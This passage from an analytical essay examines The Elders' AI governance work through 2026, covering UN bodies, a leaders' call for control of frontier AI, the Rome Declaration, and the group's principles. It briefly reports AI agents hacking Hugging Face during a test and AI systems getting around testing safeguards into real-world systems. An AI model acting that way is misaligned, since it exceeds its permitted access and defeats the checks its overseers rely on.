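Others have defended parts of the comparison. In an episode of Foreign Policy's *ProHuman*, the disarmament expert Beatrice Fihn explains why nuclear technology can be a useful analogy for AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), which came out of a meeting of Nobel laureates, describes AI as an arena of strategic competition "like nuclear weapons before it". It proposes sharing the benefits and restraining the most destabilising uses, which is close to the bargain Robinson described in Seoul.

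Some of the people who build AI also want governments to prepare. In July 2026, more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they called on Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. Such an effort is a fair answer to the objection about verification, since the tools are missing partly for lack of funding, and nuclear safeguards also took years to work out. It does not answer the objection about consent, because the signatories were asking Washington itself.

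### What exists in late 2026

Governments have carried out most of what The Elders requested in October 2024. The UN's scientific panel has 40 members and released its first assessment on 1 July 2026. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) stresses that all 193 UN member states set up the panel by resolution. The panel assesses evidence and has no power over companies or states. In September, after AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, it warned bluntly that safeguards were "unravelling".

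The two-day Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Egriselda López of El Salvador, a co-chair of the dialogue, called it the UN's first platform for discussing AI governance. The Stack quotes Secretary-General António Guterres telling the opening session that "we may be the last generation able to set the terms" on which humans and machines coexist. The dialogue gives countries without frontier developers a place to be heard, as The Elders had asked, but it does not produce rules. Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, wondered beforehand whether the member states would act. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* quotes a speaker at another Geneva event in 2026 who called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible".

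Robinson's request for binding global rules has made much less progress. In September 2026, Volker Türk, who holds Robinson's former UN human rights post, was still arguing that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the call lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). In the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments admitted that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

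The closest match to the 2023 proposal came from leaders still in office, who published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. Finland and Norway initiated the call. The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

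Reports differ on how many countries took part. At launch, the text had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, puts the number at 21 countries by the next day. No American or Chinese leader was among the original signatories, nor were the leaders of Britain and France.

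The call for verification and a new institution resembles what The Elders proposed in Seoul, though its capability thresholds are more specific than anything in that proposal. The group's idea may have reached governments, but there is no evidence that The Elders had a part in the call. *Líderes de veintidós países e instituciones piden que la IA sea supervisada* (2026), an EFE news agency report in El Pregonero, credits Finland and Norway and does not mention The Elders. The leaders pointed to recent incidents in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and into real-world systems, and those incidents are enough to explain the timing.

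"Explore" is also a cautious verb, and the leaders set no deadline. Aguirre, who heads FLI, welcomed calls for coordination that week but wanted every country to act immediately by licensing AI companies and barring those that fail basic safety requirements from its market. This would avoid part of the problem of consent, because even if the United States refuses to join an agency, its companies want to sell in Europe, Canada and Australia, where those governments can decide who sells. Restricting market access would not stop a company from training a dangerous model at home, however, which a treaty-based agency was also supposed to address.

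Any attempt to go further will probably fall to a new Secretary-General, since Guterres is leaving after a decade in office. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider the choice of his successor critical. According to Pax Christi International's *Governing AI in Geneva*, the next meetings are a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027 and an AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June.

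## The AI programme and the 2026 principles for leaders

The Elders campaigned on AI for more than two years before they had a programme for it. The programme came out of a midpoint review of their 2023–27 strategy. In July 2025 Santos, Machel, Zedillo and Clark met in Morocco with outside experts and members of the Advisory Council, which includes several of the group's donors, to discuss whether the strategy still made sense. They thought it did, with some refinements. The board agreed at its October meeting in London and added AI as a fifth programme. In The Elders' *Annual Review 2025*, Fernie calls this addition the biggest decision of the strategy review.

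The trustees explained that they had already done some work on AI, and that the subject fitted the strategy's argument that existential threats call for better leadership and more cooperation. They postponed setting the programme's objectives until their first board meeting of 2026. The group therefore committed itself to AI before deciding what governments should do about it, and its 2026 texts are not always consistent.

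The Elders list three priorities on their programme page. Governments should take responsibility for protecting people from AI by enforcing existing laws and writing new ones where they are missing. They should cooperate with each other, with companies and with groups that rarely have a say, such as human rights advocates and governments of poorer countries. They should also bring the military use of AI under international law and finish negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

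The Elders also blame the poor state of AI governance on political leaders and a lack of cooperation between countries, rather than on technical problems. This is correct for many of the harms they list. For example, a government can stop its police from using AI for mass surveillance without any new research. The view is less convincing for the most capable models because some of the necessary knowledge is missing. The 2024 letter's appeal to political will has the same weakness. But governments decide how much public money goes into safety research, so even this gap in knowledge is partly a political failure.

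### The March 2026 call to action

On 27 March 2026 The Elders published a call to action, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*. Sixteen people signed it, but only five were Elders: Santos, Robinson, Brundtland, Clark and Elbegdorj. All the active Elders had signed the 2024 letter, so the 2026 call is less clearly the position of the whole group.

The other eleven signatories came from two camps that have often argued with each other. Bengio and Russell are the best-known academics who warn about losing control of AI, and Yi Zeng runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Kate Crawford and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman have spent their careers studying how technology already affects workers, the environment and the conduct of war. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, also signed. Crawford works at Microsoft Research,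 so this time a signatory held a post at a large AI company.

The signatories wanted urgent action in three areas. On peace and security, they wrote that armed forces are building commercial AI into weapons "prematurely", that these systems already enable violations of international law, and that the biological, chemical and nuclear risks could be catastrophic. On human rights and the rule of law, they pointed to mass surveillance, discrimination and political disinformation. On the environment, they noted that AI data centres use more electricity than entire countries. This is true but sounds more alarming than it is, since one very large data centre can use more than a small country. Their point about data centres drawing on water in drought-stricken regions is stronger, because the people nearby feel the shortage directly.

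They also rejected three excuses for not regulating AI. The weakest is that companies will regulate themselves, which The Elders had already dismissed in 2023. Another is that the technology moves too quickly, but legislators can write general duties, such as reporting serious incidents, that do not go out of date with each new model. The third, that competition with other countries matters more than public safety, is harder to dismiss. The signatories replied that AI is a shared challenge and "not a race between a handful of countries or companies". This describes the situation they want, and it will not persuade a government that believes it is in a race. Such a government could still protect its citizens from surveillance or water shortages without giving a rival any advantage.

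The call does not use the word "existential", which The Elders had applied to AI since 2023, or mention the possibility that people lose control of an AI system. The Elders do use "existential" on the programme page, but their examples there, "AI-enabled nuclear and biological weapons", are dangers from people misusing AI. Since Bengio and Russell were among the signatories, the omission was probably a compromise so that both camps could sign.

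Funding may also have had a small influence. The Elders thank the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US philanthropy that promotes AI for public benefit, for supporting their AI work. FLI, which helped pay for the 2024 campaign, is much more concerned with extreme risk. But there is no evidence that the foundation influenced the wording, and The Elders kept working with FLI on their podcast, where Robinson and Russell discussed which AI behaviours governments should ban internationally.

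### Should "AI safety" include social harm?

Near the end of the call, the signatories write that AI safety "must be broadened to include its social, political, and economic impact". Many researchers use the term more narrowly, to mean preventing accidents, catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

The best reason to widen the definition of "safety" is that AI is already harming people. Someone who loses a job or a welfare payment because of a faulty system has good reason to ask why "safety" covers a hypothetical disaster and not this. A wider definition would also bring more governments into the discussion. Most countries have no frontier developers and little influence over how the leading companies train their models, but all of them have workers, courts and elections. Independent testing, incident reports and legal liability would help against both a discriminatory hiring tool and a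 model that gives advice on making pathogens.

On the other hand, a term that covers everything gives officials little idea of what to do first. A government institute can test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but it has no comparable test for a model's effect on democracy. If the same small team has to cover both, the harms in the news will probably take up most of its time. That would be a mistake where a disaster is irreversible, because a government can fix a bad welfare system but can't undo an engineered pandemic. An opponent of redistribution might also reject safety rules that are bundled with it, and a company could report progress on the easier items and call itself safe.

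Britain moved in the opposite direction in 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This made the institute's job clearer but left those problems to other regulators, who may lack the expertise.

The signatories are right that governments have to deal with all of these harms, but that does not mean one term or one office should cover them all. A sensible compromise would be a broad AI policy that includes a body with its own staff and budget for catastrophic risks. The call does not rule this out, but the signatories do not say how a government should divide its attention, which is the two camps' main disagreement.

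### The Vatican declaration

The Elders returned to extreme risks four months later, when Santos and Mukwege joined an assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war. Both signed a declaration that The Elders published as *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). Press reports usually call it the Rome Declaration. British Pugwash, a disarmament group, published it under that name, as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026), with the same preamble and six principles. Other copies differ by a few words, but the differences don't change what the participants ask for on AI.

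The press named the declaration after the city where participants signed it. The assembly met on 14 and 15 July at Borgo Laudato si', a Vatican estate in Castel Gandolfo, and moved to Rome's city hall for the signing on 16 July, according to CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026). The declaration does not mention autonomous weapons, though speakers discussed them and CADE lists them among the declaration's subjects. Its only specific rules on military AI concern nuclear forces and cyberattacks.

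On nuclear weapons, the participants said that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. They also called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and control, but didn't define "reckless". The rule on launches should be the easier one to agree on, since the American and Chinese presidents affirmed in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even under that rule, a person could decide to launch because of an AI system's mistaken warning. Karen Hallberg, the physicist who heads the Pugwash Conferences, was worried about algorithms that analyse satellite images or interpret a military situation (Dumont, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*).

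Nikita Gryazin writes in *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (European Leadership Network, 2026) that human control would in practice require leaders to know which assessments came from AI, to be able to challenge the assumptions behind them, and to have the authority and time to ignore them. Time is the hardest to guarantee, because a leader may have only minutes to respond to a missile warning. Gryazin therefore recommends taking weapons off high alert and testing crisis hotlines regularly, which governments could do without waiting for a treaty.

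The participants also addressed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. They said that no organisation should start a fully automated version of this process, and no government should permit it, "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". This condition has two weaknesses. A company could have one employee approve each step and argue that the process is not fully automated. The participants also did not say who decides whether the means to halt a system are good enough. The Arms Control Association reports that two weeks later, the developers behind "Pacing the Frontier" warned that they "could be close to automating AI research".

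Finally, the participants asked governments, companies and international organisations to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" through shared mechanisms such as verification and outside evaluations. These could let each developer check that its rivals were slowing down too, which would partly solve a problem that the 2024 letter left open.

The preamble contains a better argument for a broad view of safety than the March call does. It states that without shared facts there can be no trust, and without trust there can be no verification or restraint between nations. If this is right, disinformation is harmful in itself and also makes catastrophic harms harder to prevent.

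### The principles for leaders

On 21 September 2026, the day serving leaders published their own call for control of frontier AI, The Elders issued a set of principles for governments. In the preamble, they write that governments have failed to protect their peoples from "the existential and other threats posed by artificial intelligence". They also want the United States and China to start negotiating common safety standards. They and their co-signatories had not mentioned any government in the 2024 letter.

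The first principle, Humanity, is that AI must serve human beings and "must never control humans". In practice, a government would have to ensure that someone can shut down any powerful system, and that people can appeal to a person against an automated decision. The Elders do not say what counts as control. Taken literally, the phrase might also forbid the software that already assigns shifts to delivery drivers, though they probably did not mean that.

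Under the Safety principle, leaders may not leave the protection of their citizens to AI companies. A government that accepted this would need the legal power to delay a release and its own experts to test powerful models. If it only read the companies' test reports, it would still be leaving that protection to them.

The third principle, Cooperation, requires governments to negotiate international agreements, because no country can manage the risks alone. The Elders say such agreements can leave room for innovation and commercial competition. This is somewhat at odds with the preamble, where they blame commercial competition for driving out the cooperation people need.

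The principle of trust requires leaders to tell the public what AI can and cannot do, who is likely to gain or lose from it, and what even its developers don't yet know. A minister who announces a new data centre, for example, would have to publish the expected job losses from AI along with the expected investment. Few politicians would want to do this, which is a good reason to have the principle.

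Under the Accountability principle, governments must enforce existing law, pass the laws that are missing and break up concentrated power "where it has grown excessive". They would need competition authorities willing to act against very large firms, and liability rules for AI developers. The Elders do not discuss a trade-off in breaking up a dominant developer. It might reduce the developer's political influence, but it could also create more companies racing each other and more for inspectors to watch.

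Under the principle of solidarity, leaders should involve everyone affected by AI in decisions about it, so that people do not merely consume it or suffer from it. Consulting them would satisfy the principle only if it could change the decision. For example, a labour ministry might consult warehouse workers before approving software that monitors them, and a rich country might support seats for poorer ones in the bodies that write technical standards.

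The two remaining principles, Independence and Restraint, are the most specific, and it helps to work through an example of each.

### Independence: a state that relies on its AI supplier

Suppose a welfare ministry pays an AI company to process disability claims. The model runs on the company's servers, and the ministry lets most of its caseworkers go. A year later the company updates the model, and refusals rise sharply among people with irregular work histories. The ministry asks why, but the company says the details are a trade secret. Meanwhile, parliament is debating a law that would make AI companies liable for such errors. The company opposes it, and ministers know they cannot pay claims without the company's system.

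The Elders write that a leader "cannot govern an industry while depending on it", whether for advice, infrastructure, campaign support or the promise of jobs. They also say that core state functions must not go to systems that "neither the public nor the state can examine or hold accountable". The ministry has broken this rule. To comply, it would have needed a contract that let its own auditors test each version of the model and see records of the model's decisions. It would also have needed the right to move its data to another supplier, and enough trained staff to process claims by hand for a while.

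An openly available model on the ministry's own servers would solve part of the problem, because no company could change or withdraw it. But nobody can yet fully explain why a large model reached a particular decision, even with complete access to it. If "examine" means fully explaining each decision, the principle would keep such models out of core public services. The principle is more workable if "examine" means checking the results for errors and unfair patterns, as auditors check the work of human caseworkers.

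The first half of the principle is too strong. Governments depend on banks and power companies but still regulate them, often but not always badly. Dependence makes regulation harder, and the usual remedies are to have several suppliers and a regulator that ministers cannot overrule. Small countries will find even this expensive, so some may have to share the cost. According to The Elders, Clark discusses in an episode of the podcast how governments could cooperate to build trustworthy AI that protects their sovereignty.

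The Elders also advise leaders to listen to the AI companies that are "crying out" for stronger rules. This is compatible with the principle of Independence as long as governments have their own experts, because a company that sincerely wants regulation may still prefer the kind that suits it.

### Restraint: AI in military targeting

The Elders want the use of force to remain a human responsibility. They say leaders should reject weapons that select their own targets, as well as "commercial AI systems that shape who is targeted and how".

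An army could use a commercial model to combine phone records and drone video into a list of 300 suspected fighters. An officer who has ten hours to approve every name would have two minutes for each. If the model is right nine times out of ten, about 30 people on the list are civilians, and the officer has little chance of finding them in that time. A ban on autonomous weapons would not apply, because no weapon has selected its own target. The army would still violate Restraint, because a commercial system has shaped the list.

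Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, described the same problem at the July assembly. She said that growing dependence on automated systems changes how armies prepare and conduct operations, even when a human officially makes the final decision, and that biased data can produce biased recommendations. *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (Dumont, 2026) also reports her warning that one operator could soon supervise dozens or even hundreds of drones.

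The principle's ban on commercial systems would not cover an identical model that the army had built itself, though the danger to civilians would be the same. Many warships carry defences that automatically select and shoot down incoming missiles, because people react too slowly. Read literally, the principle rules these out, so a treaty based on it would need an exception for weapons that fire only at other weapons. Armies would also argue that good software can reduce civilian deaths by catching mistakes that tired officers make. It might, but they would have to show this with evidence from real operations, which they rarely publish.

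The Elders' position became stricter in 2026. In March, Santos and the other signatories objected that armies were adopting commercial AI "prematurely", which implies that adopting it later could be acceptable. On the programme page, the group asks for international law to govern how militaries integrate commercial AI into their operations. In September, it asked leaders to completely reject the use of commercial systems in targeting.

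### Do The Elders want a slowdown?

In a declaration they signed in July, Santos and Mukwege asked governments to make a coordinated slowdown possible. Two months later The Elders, the group both men belong to, wrote in their principles that the goal of international cooperation on AI "is not to slow progress". The two men signed the declaration as Nobel laureates, alongside scientists and religious leaders, so they did not commit the other Elders to it. But The Elders published it on their own website, and Santos chairs the group, so it is hard to treat the two texts as the views of different people.

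The two statements are compatible if read carefully. The participants in July asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. The September sentence is about the goal of cooperation, and a measure can slow something down without that being its goal, as a speed limit slows cars in order to prevent crashes. "Progress" is also broader than "frontier AI development". Hospitals could keep finding new uses for existing models while the leading companies waited to train more powerful ones.

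The difference in emphasis still matters because the principles contain nothing about verifying a slowdown or about self-improving AI, and a company that opposed any limit on training could quote the third principle in its own defence. The most likely explanation is that the Elders wanted the United States and China to open negotiations, and neither government was likely to join talks about falling behind. But this left the group more cautious than some industry developers were in "Pacing the Frontier". FLI, its partner on the podcast, also used plainer language, and Aguirre openly welcomed the calls for "pacing" that leaders made at the UN that week.
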